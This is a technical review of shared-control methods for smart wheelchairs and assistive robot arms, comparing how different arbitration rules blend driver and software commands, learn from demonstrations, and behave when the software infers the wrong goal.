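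Ten volunteers tried the controller in a virtual-reality corridor with a left turn. To imitate impairments, the researchers either restrained the thumb's movement to the left or tripled any steering input that lasted more than 0.3 s. In one example with the restraint, the planner took over the turning while the volunteer kept most of the control of speed. The results consist mainly of such examples and questionnaires, so they show that the weights adapt but not how much safer the driving became.

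Seven volunteers adjusted their own steering as the controller learned. The other three kept making the same movements and let the controller compensate, until the chair was almost driving itself. The motivation term did not prevent this because it rewards the software for using the driver's input, whether or not the driver is making an effort.

### The CoNav Chair

The software in the CoNav Chair does not measure skill at all. The driver first selects a destination, and the chair can then drive there on its own. If the driver uses the joystick on the way, the chair follows an average of the driver's path and its own, and the driver's weight depends on how often he or she intervenes. Xu and colleagues print this weight as 1 − e^n, where n is the number of joystick inputs within a set time. That would make it negative, so a minus sign is probably missing:

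driver's weight = 1 − e^(−n), so α = e^(−n)

With no input, α is 1 and the software drives alone. One input lowers α to 0.37, two to 0.14 and three to 0.05.

The EPFL controller treats frequent commands as a sign of difficulty and gives more help, whereas the CoNav Chair treats nearly the same signal as a sign of intent and gives less. Either can be right, depending on the driver. Command frequency alone can't distinguish a driver who keeps correcting a bad route, and should get more authority, from one whose tremor produces a stream of inputs, and who may need less.

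In an early test with four corridor layouts, Xu and colleagues found shared control faster, smoother and safer than either manual or autonomous driving. Their later evaluation had 21 healthy adults aged 18 to 45, nearly all of whom had never used a wheelchair. Each drove about 25 m along a corridor twice in each mode, with eight whiteboards and two inflatable mannequins as obstacles.

| Measure | Manual | Autonomous | Shared |
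|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 42 runs | 27 | 158 | 18 |
| Mean time | 92.1 s | 72.8 s | 72.5 s |
| Mean path length | 26.0 m | 25.6 m | 25.3 m |
| Joystick use | 61% | None | 14% |
| Median ratings on three safety statements (out of 5) | 4, 4, 4 | 2, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Favourite mode | 6 people | Nobody | 15 people |

Shared control was significantly faster than manual driving and needed much less joystick use, but the difference in collisions was not significant (p = 0.126). With occasional corrections by the driver, shared control had 89 percent fewer collisions than autonomous driving, a significant difference. That reduction is impressive, although autonomous driving is a low standard for safety, with almost four collisions per run.

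Part of that improvement may come from practice. Everyone drove manually first, then rode in the autonomous chair, and used shared control last. By then they knew the course and had seen where the software tended to go wrong. The time comparison also leaves out nine runs that a collision cut short, five of them under shared control.

People who had used a joystick or wheelchair before were more likely to prefer manual control, so the 15 votes for shared control are a poor guide to what experienced wheelchair users would choose. Several participants also complained of a delay. They pushed the joystick again to correct the direction, and then the chair turned too far. Xu and colleagues blame the hardware, but the weighting may have made the overshoot worse, because each extra push raises the driver's weight.

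### Whether steady help reduces skill

Shared control can also reduce how much practice a driver gets. In the CoNav figures, joystick use of 61 percent over 92 s comes to about 56 s of steering per run, compared with about 10 s under shared control. If people need regular practice to keep their skills, this much help could make them worse at driving without it.

*Proximal State Nudging* (2026), which proposes a form of shared control designed to preserve learning, cites studies of skill loss from automation in aviation, driving and surgery. In medicine, even experts performed worse once the assistance was gone. The paper also notes that methods that intervene as little as possible preserve the person's control but do not take learning into account. This applies to most of the adaptive chairs. Their designers hope that giving less help will protect skills, but they do not measure whether it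 does.

A similar idea in research on learning movements, the "guidance hypothesis", is that too much help during training impairs learning, because people never have to work out how to correct their own errors. *A robotic wheelchair trainer*, by Laura Marchal-Crespo and colleagues, tested this by randomly assigning 22 children without disabilities to train with or without guidance. The children followed a line on the floor while chasing a small robot. In the guided group, the joystick pushed the child's hand towards the right steering movement, with a force that faded to about a fifth of its initial strength over seven and a half minutes.

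Both groups then drove without guidance. The children who had trained with guidance reduced their steering error more than the others (p = 0.031), who did not improve significantly. An eight-year-old girl with cerebral palsy also improved after guided training, by a larger percentage than the unguided children. This is good evidence that help does not have to prevent learning, at least within one session. But the guidance faded on a schedule and acted on the child's hand, and the help in most shared-control chairs does neither.

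The force also faded too fast for some children, whose errors rose again in the later guided trials. The researchers suggest reducing it only as a child's steering improves. How and colleagues summarise a study with a similar approach, in which trainers reduced the help by hand as children progressed. Four children with cerebral palsy used a line-following wheelchair for two hours a week over eight weeks, and three of them learned at least three independent driving skills. The study was small, but it lasted much longer than a single session and involved children who might use such a chair.

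Learning from errors may not suit everyone. In *Evaluation of the feasibility of an error-minimized approach*, Smith, Miller and colleagues propose using shared control to minimize errors while older adults with cognitive impairment learn to drive, because existing training may not meet their needs.

None of these wheelchair studies measured how people drove unaided after months of daily help, so the size of any skill loss is unknown. Measuring it would be especially hard in people with progressive diseases, whose driving may get worse no matter how much they practise.

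## Learning from driving data when and how to help

The adaptive chairs change the amount of help as the driver's performance changes, but an engineer still decides which signs of trouble count and what kind of help follows. Other researchers record people driving, or helping someone else to drive, and fit the rule to the recordings. They differ in what they want the software to learn:

| What the software learns | What the researchers record | How the chair uses it |
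|---|---|---|
| How much freedom a manoeuvre allows | Repeated drives through similar places | To set the driver's share |
| When a helper would step in, and with what command | One person helping another to drive | To replace the helper |
| How people move | Ordinary driving or walking | To make the planner's commands feel familiar |
| A complete navigation policy | Many hours of travel, with camera images | To drive the chair alone |

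Leuven's driver models also came from recorded driving, but the software used them to interpret the joystick.

### Freedom at a doorway

People who drive through the same door several times take nearly the same path between the doorposts but different paths in the room beyond. In *Machine Learning for Shared Control with Assistive Machines*, Argall treats this variation as a measure of how much freedom the task allows.

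Goil, Derry and Argall (2013), in *Using Machine Learning to Blend Human and Robot Controls*, built a rule on this idea. The driver presses a button to ask for help, the software finds the door, and a planner steers towards a point one metre inside it. The forward speed is the plain average of the driver's and the planner's. The turning rate is a linear blend in which the software's share is

α = 1 − exp(−Δω/3σ)

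Here Δω is the difference between the driver's turning rate and the planner's, and σ is the spread of the demonstrators' turning rates in similar situations. A factor of 3 worked better than 1 or 2.

The software estimates σ with a Gaussian mixture model. Each recorded moment consists of the distances to the nearest obstacles on the left, in front and on the right, the forward speed, and the turning rate. The model describes all these moments as a few overlapping clusters, each with a bell-shaped spread. Goil and colleagues used three. For a new situation x, the software first works out how far each cluster k is responsible for it:

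h_k = π_k·N_k(x) / Σ_j π_j·N_j(x)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the recorded moments and N_k(x) is its density at x. It then combines the clusters' spreads:

σ² = Σ_k h_k²·σ_k²

where σ_k is the spread of turning rates that remains in cluster k once the situation is known.

Take a simplified model with invented numbers, one input (the distance to the nearest obstacle) and two clusters of equal size. In the door-frame cluster, the distance averages 0.2 m with a spread of 0.1 m, and turning rates vary by 0.05 rad/s. In the open-room cluster, the distance averages 1 m with a spread of 0.3 m, and turning rates vary by 0.30 rad/s. At a distance of 0.4 m, the densities are proportional to e⁻²/0.1 = 1.35 and e⁻²/0.3 = 0.45. The responsibilities are therefore 0.75 and 0.25, and

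σ = √(0.75² × 0.05² + 0.25² × 0.30²) ≈ 0.084 rad/s

If the driver turns left at 0.5 rad/s and the planner at 0.2 rad/s, Δω is 0.3 and α is 0.70. The same two commands give different results closer to the frame and further away:

| Distance to nearest obstacle | σ (rad/s) | α | Turning rate sent to the motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 0.050 | 0.87 | 0.24 rad/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.084 | 0.70 | 0.29 rad/s |
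| 1 m | 0.300 | 0.28 | 0.41 rad/s |

The formula also limits how far the driver can pull the chair away from the planner's turn. The pull is Δω·exp(−Δω/3σ), which peaks when Δω equals 3σ and then shrinks. In the door frame, the driver can add at most 0.055 rad/s, and steering harder past that peak reduces the effect. This protects well against a spasm but weakens deliberate hard steering when the planner is wrong.

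Goil and colleagues tested the rule only in simulation, with six demonstrations for each of four door layouts. The chair never hit anything, although the tester deliberately steered hard left and right with a game controller. Compared with a rule that set the shares by obstacle distance and speed, the learned rule gave the driver more control when leaving the doorway but less when approaching it, while the chair was still far from any obstacle. The demonstrators had varied how they left the doorway but had not shown the full range of ways to approach it. Low variation can mean that a manoeuvre is delicate or just that nobody demonstrated an alternative, and the model cannot distinguish the two. More demonstrations would fix this gap, although Goil and colleagues acknowledge that this solution scales badly to many kinds of situation.

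### A human helper as the teacher

In *When and How to Help*, Soh and Demiris (2013) at Imperial College recorded examples of help instead of expert driving. They imagine an occupational therapist who takes over the controls whenever a child gets stuck, and a chair that learns from her to do the same when she is away. They care about timing because too little help may frustrate the child, and the child may come to rely on too much.

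Their software uses two Gaussian processes, the method Leuven used to model individual drivers. One is trained on the whole demonstration and estimates the probability that the helper would step in. The other is trained only on the moments when the helper stepped in, and predicts the helper's command. When the probability reaches 0.5, the software takes over completely, so α jumps from 0 to 1.

Twelve able-bodied people aged 21 to 38 drove a course with two sharp right turns while the software weakened their right turns to imitate an impairment. A lower-level safeguard against collisions was also running.

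| Lap, in the order driven | Mean time |
|---|---|
| Normal control | 48.5 s |
| Weakened right turns, no help | 76.7 s |
| Weakened right turns, human helper | 44.6 s |
| Weakened right turns, software trained on the previous lap | 56.1 s |

The learned help cut lap time by 27 percent compared with no help. Practice may explain part of this, because everyone drove the laps in the same order. The lap with the human helper was even faster than the first lap with normal control. But a simulated driver, which does not improve with practice, improved similarly with the learned help. Its lap time fell from 59.1 to 42.6 s after one demonstration and to 40.4 s after three, matching the human helper.

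The software took over at the two sharp turns and left drivers alone on the gentler right turns on the way back, which is also good evidence that it had learned when to step in. Of the 11 people who completed the questionnaire, 63 percent liked having the software's help, and the same proportion liked having the human's help.

Kucukyilmaz and Demiris replaced the takeovers with continuous sharing. The driver and a remote helper each held a joystick that could push back against the hand, and virtual springs connected both joysticks to the command sent to the chair. A third spring pulled that command towards zero. All three springs were equally stiff, so the command settled at

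u = (u_driver + u_helper)/3

This is a linear blend with α fixed at 0.5 and the resulting speed reduced to two thirds. If the driver pushed fully forward and the helper held the second joystick at its centre, the chair went at a third of full speed. The software learned from a single lap where the helper would hold the second joystick, given the obstacles, the chair's speed and the driver's input, but it did not learn the weight α.

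Half of the 24 able-bodied participants drove with the human helper, and half with software that had learned from her. Laps took significantly longer with the software, although the chair kept a similar distance from obstacles. The software's commands were much jerkier than the helper's, but drivers moved their own joysticks more smoothly with the software. In the questionnaire, participants could not tell whether a person or a program was helping, and both groups tended to think it was a robot.

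These results show that software can imitate a helper fairly well after one lap, but the experiment had no comparison laps without help, so it could not show whether the help was useful.

### Planners that move like people

The Málaga team, by contrast, learned from people so that drivers like those who had fought CARMEN would notice corrections less. In *Learning-Based Adaptation for Personalized Mobility Assistance*, Urdiales-García, Peula-Palacios and colleagues used case-based reasoning, which stores past situations with what the driver did in each and looks up the closest match to the current one.

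A later planner learned from a group instead of one driver. In *A Biomimetical Dynamic Window Approach to Navigation for Collaborative Control*, Ballesteros, Urdiales and colleagues (2017) kept the dynamic window method but based its scoring of commands on the recorded paths of volunteers with various motor disabilities, who had moved around a hospital with a rollator (a wheeled walking frame). Of the reactive planners compared, theirs had the highest success rate and produced paths most like those of patients using a robotic rollator.

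This suggests that a planner can be both humanlike and competent. It is only indirect evidence that wheelchair drivers would disagree less with such a planner, because the comparison was with people on foot, who may take a corner quite differently. Low disagreement is also not enough by itself, since software that copied a driver perfectly would produce no disagreement but also give no help.

Poon, Cui and colleagues, in *Learning from Demonstration for Locally Assistive Mobility Aids*, recorded an able-bodied expert driving and used the recordings to train software that gives short-term driving help without a map. But a person with a hand impairment may push the joystick in ways the expert never did, so the software may misread the input. Recordings of a helper avoid this problem because they pair the impaired driver's own joystick signals with the command that would have helped.

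### ChairNav

Wheelchair recordings are scarce, but delivery companies have hundreds of hours of video from robots on pavements. In *ChairNav*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used such data to train a wheelchair for outdoor travel. The chair drives itself until the user moves the joystick, then follows the joystick until it springs back to the centre. ChairNav never blends its commands with the driver's, so the α of a linear blend would always be either 1 or 0, and the user decides which.

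Huang and colleagues trained the model in three stages:

1. They took an existing navigation model and trained it further on 170 hours of delivery-robot driving. The robot's camera sits 0.44 m above the ground and the wheelchair's 1.47 m, so they masked the parts of each image that the wheelchair's camera would not see. They also recalculated the robots' paths to fit the way a wheelchair accelerates and turns.
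2. They trained it on 3.19 hours of people driving the wheelchair.
3. They personalised it with 0.48 hours of joystick corrections, taken from 1,117 occasions when one user took over.

A user takes over only after the chair has started to go wrong, partly because people need time to react. The software therefore goes back up to four seconds before each takeover and constructs a path from there that joins the user's corrected route. It pairs this path with the one the model had planned. Training then makes the corrected path more probable and the original less so, by reducing

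−log[1/(1 + e^(r_original − r_corrected))]

where each r is the logarithm of the factor by which this stage of training has changed that path's probability. (The published version also multiplies the difference by a constant.) At the start both are zero and the expression equals 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the corrected path and halves that of the original, it falls to 0.22.

The personalised model did much better on one route and hardly better on another:

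| Drives | Time under software control, before / after personalising | Distance between takeovers, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 km route, one recorded drive each | 91.8% / 93.4% | 29.2 m / 57.4 m |
| 2.8 km route, one drive each | 70.6% / 73.5% | 20.9 m / 21.7 m |
| All recorded drives | 77.9% / 84.9% | 23.3 m / 29.6 m |

The abstract reports the 93.4 percent, but the 84.9 percent is a better guide to what a user could expect because it covers 7.8 km on three routes. At that level, the user still has to take over about every half minute, which means watching the pavement constantly and being able to work a joystick quickly. Many of the people who most need help with driving could not do that.

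It is also unclear how much the model learned about the user's preferences. On the 1.6 km route, corrections to the left fell from 38 to 15, while corrections to the right stayed at 12, so personalisation may mostly have removed a tendency to drift right. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that takeovers include both preferences and corrections of the system's faults, and that the training doesn't distinguish between them.

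Training on the delivery-robot data first helped the model predict steering. Its average sideways error when predicting the next three seconds of human driving was 6.7 cm, compared with 8.2 cm for a model trained only on the wheelchair recordings. However, the wheelchair-only model was better at predicting how far forward the chair would go, and its total error was smaller. Data from robots of a different size and speed may be more useful for learning where to drive than how fast.

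### The wrong teacher, place or driver

Software that learns to help from demonstrations also learns the demonstrator's habits. In the study by Kucukyilmaz and Demiris, when the helper intervened only weakly during the training lap, the software predicted weaker help than she gave on later laps. When she dominated the training lap, it predicted stronger help. One lap is too short to separate what a driver needs from how the helper happened to behave that day.

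Few of the recordings come from people with impairments, and the drivers in both Imperial experiments were able-bodied. Peula, Urdiales and colleagues point out in *Case-based reasoning emulation of persons for wheelchair navigation* that each disability affects driving differently and that disabled testers are hard to recruit. *Federated Learning from Demonstration for Active Assistance to Smart Wheelchair Users* proposes learning from many wheelchair users, mainly because learned behaviour transfers poorly to new surroundings.

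The most direct test of these problems is a simulation by Schettino, Santos and Mercorelli (2025) in *Investigating Learning Assistance by Demonstration for Robotic Wheelchairs*. They distorted a simulated driver's commands to imitate hand impairments and trained a neural network to supply a helper's turning commands.

The first test was how well the network predicted help in a new place. As training went on, the network seemed to do well on further laps of the training course, even along a different route, but its errors on a separate course began to rise because it had been memorising features of the training course. The earlier Imperial studies had tested their software on the course or in the room where it had learned, so this problem could easily have gone unnoticed. Recording the same amount of demonstration data on two courses instead of one reduced the error on a third.

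With these improvements, the learned help worked on an unfamiliar course for all five simulated impairments. One driver's average lap time fell from 326 to 248 s, compared with 179 s without an impairment. The share of time spent getting clear of collisions fell from 23.3 to 3.6 percent.

Schettino and colleagues then gave two of the drivers each other's software. The changes are relative to driving without help:

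| Driver and measure | Own software | The other driver's software |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1, lap time | 24% shorter | 36% longer |
| Driver 1, share of time clearing collisions | 85% lower | 59% lower |
| Driver 2, lap time | 15% shorter | 31% longer |
| Driver 2, share of time clearing collisions | 75% lower | 42% lower |

The mismatched software often steered the chair into the wrong room, but it still helped in narrow passages. Schettino and colleagues explain that the sensors detect walls the same way whoever is driving, but the meaning of a joystick movement depends on the driver's impairment. They suggest that chairs could share what they learn about obstacles and learn to interpret the joystick separately for each driver. They did not test a general version trained on many drivers, so the experiment does not show whether personal software works better.

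The simulation also made the helper's job easier than it is in practice. The simulated helper's commands were the driver's own commands before the distortion, so they always matched where the driver wanted to go. A therapist has to guess where the driver wants to go, and the software would learn her wrong guesses too.

The simulated impairments also did not change over time, but many people have good and bad days. Software fitted to someone's steering on a good day could suit them less well on a bad one. Frequent retraining might solve this, but it would keep changing how the chair responds. Argall warns against learning so fast that users can no longer predict what the automation will do or when it will take control, since frustration with unintuitive control has led people to give up assistive devices.

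## What each rule does when the goal is wrong

The mismatched software in the simulation by Schettino and colleagues often steered the chair into the wrong room. The effect of such a mistake depends on the arbitration rule, and one example is enough to compare the rules. A driver enters a room and wants to stop at a desk on her left, but the software predicts that she will leave by a door on the right. She commands a turn of +0.5 rad/s (positive is left), and the software computes −0.2 rad/s. Both commands have a forward speed of 0.5 m/s. The sensors have detected every obstacle, so only the goal is wrong.

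### How hard the driver has to push

Under plain linear blending, the chair's turning rate is

ω = (1 − α)·0.5 + α·(−0.2) = 0.5 − 0.7α

On the Imperial chair, α was 0.31 at a distance of one metre from a door and 15 degrees off. With that value, the chair turns left at 0.28 rad/s, a little over half of what the driver asked for. She can compensate by asking for more. To get 0.5 rad/s, she needs a command d that satisfies (1 − α)·d − 0.2α = 0.5, so

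d = (0.5 + 0.2α)/(1 − α)

For α = 0.31, this is about 0.81 rad/s.

The joystick limits how far she can compensate. Carlson and Demiris set the Imperial chair's maximum turning rate at 90 degrees, or 1.57 radians, per second. Putting d = 1.57 into the formula gives

α = (1.57 − 0.5)/(1.57 + 0.2) ≈ 0.60

Above this value, she can't get the turn she wants, however far she pushes. Her original push produces no turn at α ≈ 0.71, where 0.5 − 0.7α = 0, and above that the chair turns right. Above α = 1.57/1.77 ≈ 0.89, it turns right even if she pushes fully left.

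| Software's share α | Turn from a push of 0.5 rad/s | Push needed for a turn of 0.5 rad/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 left | 0.50 |
| 0.31 | 0.28 left | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 left | 1.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 left | 1.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 right | 3.30 (out of reach) |

These bounds apply to a driver who can use the joystick's full range. A tired driver who can push it only 60 percent of the way can't get the wanted turn above α ≈ 0.39, instead of 0.60. A driver using a sip-and-puff switch can't compensate at all, because the switch's commands have a fixed strength.

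### Rules with no goal to get wrong

A safeguard does not predict whether the driver wants to go through the door, so the chair turns left at 0.5 rad/s until the desk is near. The safeguard intervenes only then, because it treats the desk as an obstacle. A planner that takes its target from the joystick, like the one in the University College London test, avoids the mistake in the same way. However, neither can plan an approach to the door when the driver does want to go through it.

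On NavChair, the result depends on which wrong mode is running. In door passage mode, the chair stays close to the joystick direction, so a clear push towards the desk takes the driver there, although with less clearance from obstacles than in the default mode. Wall following mode is more misleading because a slight push towards the desk has no effect, but steering far enough away from the wall ends the mode, and the chair suddenly responds to her steering again.

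### Rules that give a deviating driver less control

The Imperial chair is slow to stop helping the driver towards the door because its confidence C depends on the chair's position and heading, not on the joystick. The driver has to turn the chair away first. One metre from the door, C falls below the threshold of 0.2 only when the chair points about 55 degrees away from it. At half a metre, the angle is 100 degrees. If the chair starts a metre away and 15 degrees off, the driver has to turn it about another 40 degrees before the help stops.

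The chair also slows down while she does this, because the Imperial rule reduces speed when the two commands disagree. It starts along the same curve as under plain blending with α = 0.31, but at only about 0.2 m/s. She would get away sooner if the desk were also on the list of targets. If the desk were a metre away and 45 degrees to the left, the software's confidence in the desk would overtake its confidence in the door after a turn of only 15 degrees, and it would start helping her towards the desk.

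CARMEN's efficiency weighting can mark a driver down for leaving the wrong goal. Suppose the door lies exactly where the software is steering, 22 degrees to the right, and the driver steers straight at the desk, 45 degrees to the left. The desk is also the nearest obstacle. With all three constants again set to 1 per radian, the scores are:

| | Driver | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | 0.46 | 0.68 |
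| Directness | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Safety | 0 | 0.69 |
| Efficiency | 0.26 | 0.79 |

With k = 0.5, the software's share is 0.76, which is above the bound of 0.71. The chair therefore goes almost straight ahead, slightly to the right, at about half the speed that the driver and the software each commanded. If the desk had been the target, the same push would have had an efficiency of 0.49, so most of the driver's lost authority comes from the wrong target and the rest from the desk counting as an obstacle.

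The doorway rule that Goil and colleagues learned from demonstrations has a similar problem. Its α increases with the difference between the two turning rates, here 0.7 rad/s. With the open-room figures used earlier, α is 0.54 and the chair turns left at only 0.12 rad/s. Pushing harder makes little difference, because the rule limits the left turn to 0.13 rad/s. This mistake should be less common on their chair, because the driver has to press a button to ask for help with a door. The CoNav Chair instead lowers α with each joystick input in a set period, so a few pushes towards the desk give the driver most of the control.

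### How long a wrong belief lasts

Bayesian inference uses the joystick input, but it takes time to correct a mistake. Suppose the software's odds are 9 to 1 for the door over the desk, and each new joystick sample is twice as likely if the driver wants the desk as if they want the door. Each sample then halves the odds on the door, from 9 to 4.5, 2.25, 1.13 and 0.56, so the desk becomes the more likely goal after four samples. If the odds start at 99 to 1, it takes seven.

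Reversing the belief takes much longer when the samples are less informative. If each one favours the desk by only 1.2 to 1, because the interface is crude or the driver's hand is unsteady, it takes 13 samples from starting odds of 9 to 1 and 26 from 99 to 1.

These numbers assume that the samples are independent, but when software reads the joystick ten times a second, a one-second push is mostly one decision recorded ten times. Software that treats the readings as independent can abandon the door in under a second, but an accidental push of the same length could take it from even odds to about 1,000 to 1 for the wrong goal.

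Demeester and colleagues found that the software can keep helping with the old plan after the driver has changed her intention. Their framework includes a term for switched plans, which can reduce this delay. If each sample favours the correct goal by 2 to 1, a belief of 99 to 1 in the old goal reverses after seven samples, or after four if the software allows a 5 percent chance of a switch before each sample. However, allowing for switches also limits how certain the software can become when the driver keeps to her plan. In this example, its belief in the correct goal levels off at about 95 percent.

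Trautman's probabilistic method can respond to the first push if the planner still includes a route to the desk among its options. Suppose the planner gives the door a weight of 0.9 and the desk 0.1, with the same γ and variance as in the example with the post, now applied to turning rates. For the driver's push of 0.5 rad/s, the door scores 0.9 × exp(−0.7²/0.2) ≈ 0.08 and the desk scores 0.1, so the chair turns towards the desk. If the desk's weight is below about 0.08, the door scores higher, and the chair follows a linear blend with α = 0.8 and turns right.

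Drivers also adapt to the help, which makes their commands harder to interpret. Aronson and Short (2024) point out in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* that inference methods usually assume people steer the same way with and without assistance. A driver who has learned to ask for 0.81 rad/s to get 0.5 breaks that assumption. Software with a model of her unassisted driving might infer a goal further left than the desk.

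The software can also assign such a high probability to the wrong goal that the user can't get away from it. *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (Jeon, Losey and Sadigh, 2020) analyses a robot arm whose pull towards a goal increases with distance. When α is 0.5 and the software gives the wrong goal a probability of 1, the arm stops where the user's push balances the pull, so even a full push moves it only a fixed distance from that goal. In simulations, some users who changed their minds after the software had settled on their first goal could not get away from it. Training the controller to preserve inputs that led towards every goal made escape easier.

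### When the goal is missing from the list

These problems are worse if the desk is not among the goals the software considers. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), a paper on robot arms, notes that people could want an infinite number of things, and that the robot can infer the true goal only if that goal is among its candidates.

More evidence doesn't solve this problem, because the software usually scales the probabilities of the known goals to add up to 1. Suppose the only known goals are two doors, and the driver's path towards the desk has a probability of 0.001 if she wants the first door and 0.0001 if she wants the second. Neither door explains the path well, but after scaling, the software assigns the first door a probability of 91 percent. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a simulated arm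 moving towards an unknown goal. The belief in one of the known goals quickly went to 1, and a rule that sets α by belief would then have left the user with no control.

*Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) describes the resulting deadlock. A user wanted to open a drawer, but the robot had only two possible goals to choose from, a notepad and a roll of tape. Its estimate gradually settled on the notepad, which lay next to the drawer, and it kept resisting as the user steered towards the drawer.

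*Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* measured how much harm this can do. Eighteen people used a joystick to make a robot arm grasp an object behind two others. In one condition, the software knew about only the two objects in front. People took significantly longer with its help than without it. On a 7-point scale, their average frustration was 5.3 with the help and 1.6 without it, and their average trust in the robot was 2.1 with the help and 4.3 without it. Nobody preferred this kind of help. One participant thought the robot was in an infinite loop because it kept switching between the two objects it knew about.

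This is good evidence that help towards a wrong goal can be worse than no help, although the researchers designed the task to be easy without help and difficult with it. The finding probably applies to wheelchairs too, since the same blending formula and kind of goal list lead to the same conflict. The bounds on α apply to any machine that averages two commands, with its own limits in place of 1.57 rad/s. The frequency of the problem is less likely to be the same, because a tabletop may have many objects within reach of an arm, while a wheelchair in a corridor may have only one or two likely destinations.

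### Capping the software's share

The simplest remedy is to limit α. *Assistive Teleoperation* places help on a spectrum from timid to aggressive and counts a rule as very aggressive if α can be large even when the robot has low confidence in its prediction. A cap rules out the most extreme cases. In the grasping experiment, α never went above 0.8, and *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* credits this limit with letting users reach the right object despite the robot's resistance.

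In the scene with the desk, a cap of 0.8 does not give the driver much. A full push to the left produces a turn of

0.2 × 1.57 − 0.8 × 0.2 ≈ 0.15 rad/s

which is less than a third of the turn she wants. If she can push the joystick only 60 percent of the way, she gets 0.03 rad/s. A cap of 0.6 would put the full turn within reach of a driver with normal strength, but the right value depends on the individual.

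In a separate experiment, Aronson and Short tested what people can do against help that is always wrong. They set up a robot arm in a public walkway and invited passers-by to pick up one of two cups of sweets. The software was not programmed with the cups as goals and instead pulled the arm towards three arbitrary points around them. Everyone made four attempts with α at 0.5, and the researchers then changed the difficulty based on how each person had done.

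| People | Software's share α | Speed | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30, first set | 0.5 | Normal | 42 of 120 |
| 16 with no more than one success | 0.2 | Half | 61 of 64 |
| 9 with two successes | 0.5 | Normal | 16 of 36 |
| 5 with three or four successes | 0.8 | One and a half times normal | 10 of 20 |

The jump to 95 percent suggests that people can handle wrong help if the software's share of control is small enough, although the arm was also slower and they had already practised. At α = 0.8, by the published formula, a user's full push was only a quarter as strong as the software's pull, so the five best users could not simply overpower it. Some participants said they looked for positions where the arm stayed almost still, then made small adjustments on the way down. This takes skill and patience, and a wheelchair driver may not have room for it next to a doorpost.

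When a driver with tremor does want to go through the door, a cap on the software's share of control lets through a small, predictable part of her tremor. If the tremor swings her turning command by 0.5 rad/s to either side, a cap of 0.8 lets through at least 0.1 rad/s of each swing, and a cap of 0.6 at least 0.2. The software doesn't have to judge whether she intends to turn.

### Releasing a driver who disagrees

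A break-away rule returns control to the user when the user's command and the software's differ strongly. Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues (2015), in *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation*, used one for a robot arm that two people with tetraplegia controlled through electrodes in the brain. Normally, the software's share of control rose smoothly with its confidence, up to a maximum that the researchers adapted to each user. When the two commands differed greatly, the user's share rose instead. The system as a whole made the tasks easier than direct control did, but that result does not show how much the break-away rule contributed.

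In the scene, the driver's command and the software's differ by 67 degrees, measured as in the CARMEN example, so a break-away threshold of 60 degrees would free her immediately. But if a spasm threw her hand 70 degrees off course while she was heading for a door she did want, the same threshold would remove the software's help just when she needed it.

The software could wait until the disagreement has lasted half a second. That would filter out most tremor, which changes direction several times a second, but not a longer spasm or a steady pull to one side. At 0.5 m/s, the chair would also travel 25 cm towards the wrong door before the software released a driver who had meant to leave.

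### Adding "none of these"

Zurek and colleagues proposed a rule that asks how well each goal explains the user's path, rather than only which goal explains it best. For each goal, the software calculates the extra cost of the path so far, meaning how much more it costs than the best route, assuming that the user completes it as well as possible from here on. The confidence in the goal is then

β = t·k/(2 × extra cost)

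where t is the number of time steps and k is the number of dimensions in the robot's command. They define the blending weight as the user's share, so the software's share is

α = 1 − 1/β if β is above 1, and 0 otherwise

With ten time steps and a two-dimensional command, t·k is 20. If the extra cost is 2, β is 5 and α is 0.8. If the extra cost is 10 or more, β is at most 1 and the user has full control. The software therefore stops helping when even the most likely goal explains the user's commands poorly, although a scaled belief might still be close to 1.

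Eleven people tested the rule by steering a simulated arm from a keyboard. When the goal was on the list, the rule did about as well as an ordinary blend whose α depended on the distance to the predicted goal. On two tasks not on the list, it led to significantly less effort and error than the ordinary blend and was about as good as no help. Users still rated it poorly on those tasks, presumably because getting control back did not make them easier. Ratings improved after the software learned the missing tasks from five demonstrations each. A wheelchair could learn the way to a desk similarly if someone could drive it there a few times without help.

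Tremor is the main difficulty here too. A driver who weaves towards a known door builds up extra cost and may get no help reaching it. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very noisy operator could appear to be doing something new.

The software can reduce this risk by allowing for unsteady commands. *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* (Jain and Argall, 2018) includes an adjustable measure of how rationally a person's actions serve the goal. Setting it lower for a driver with tremor makes the software infer less from each push. But this also makes a deliberate turn towards the desk less informative, which in the Bayesian example raises the number of samples needed from four to 13.

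Another approach is to estimate the command the driver meant to give before inferring her goal from it. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (2020) argues that the software should base its decisions on intended commands rather than the ones the driver actually gives. This makes sense for tremor, because averaging a rapid back-and-forth movement may reveal the intended direction quite well. Estimating the intended command is harder if an impairment always pushes the joystick the same way, because the software then needs information about the driver's usual error.

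### Asking the driver

The remaining remedy is for the chair to stop and ask the driver to accept or reject the door as the goal. The Dublin walker did something similar at a T-junction, where the stop, the spoken message and the turn together took about seven seconds. An occasional delay of this length is acceptable, but one at every doorway would be tiresome.

The method of answering also has to suit the driver. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* notes that natural language could help clarify what someone wants but is not a viable interface for many disabled users. A single switch for yes and no would suit more people. But if the software offered only known goals, the driver would also need a way to answer "none of these".

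Software can also get a clearer answer without a question. *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020) proposes help that draws more informative commands from the user. If the desk and a door were both on the left, for example, the chair could first move to a spot from which they lay in clearly different directions. The driver's next push would then say more about what she wanted. This may be less intrusive than a question, but the driver has to accept a movement that does not obviously serve her goal, and tremor can still obscure her answer.

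It also helps if the driver knows what the software has inferred. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024) points out that people can struggle to work this out from the robot's movements alone, and that showing them the inferred goal changes how they act. If the chair shows that it is heading for the door, the driver can correct it at once instead of first wondering why it turns so slowly.

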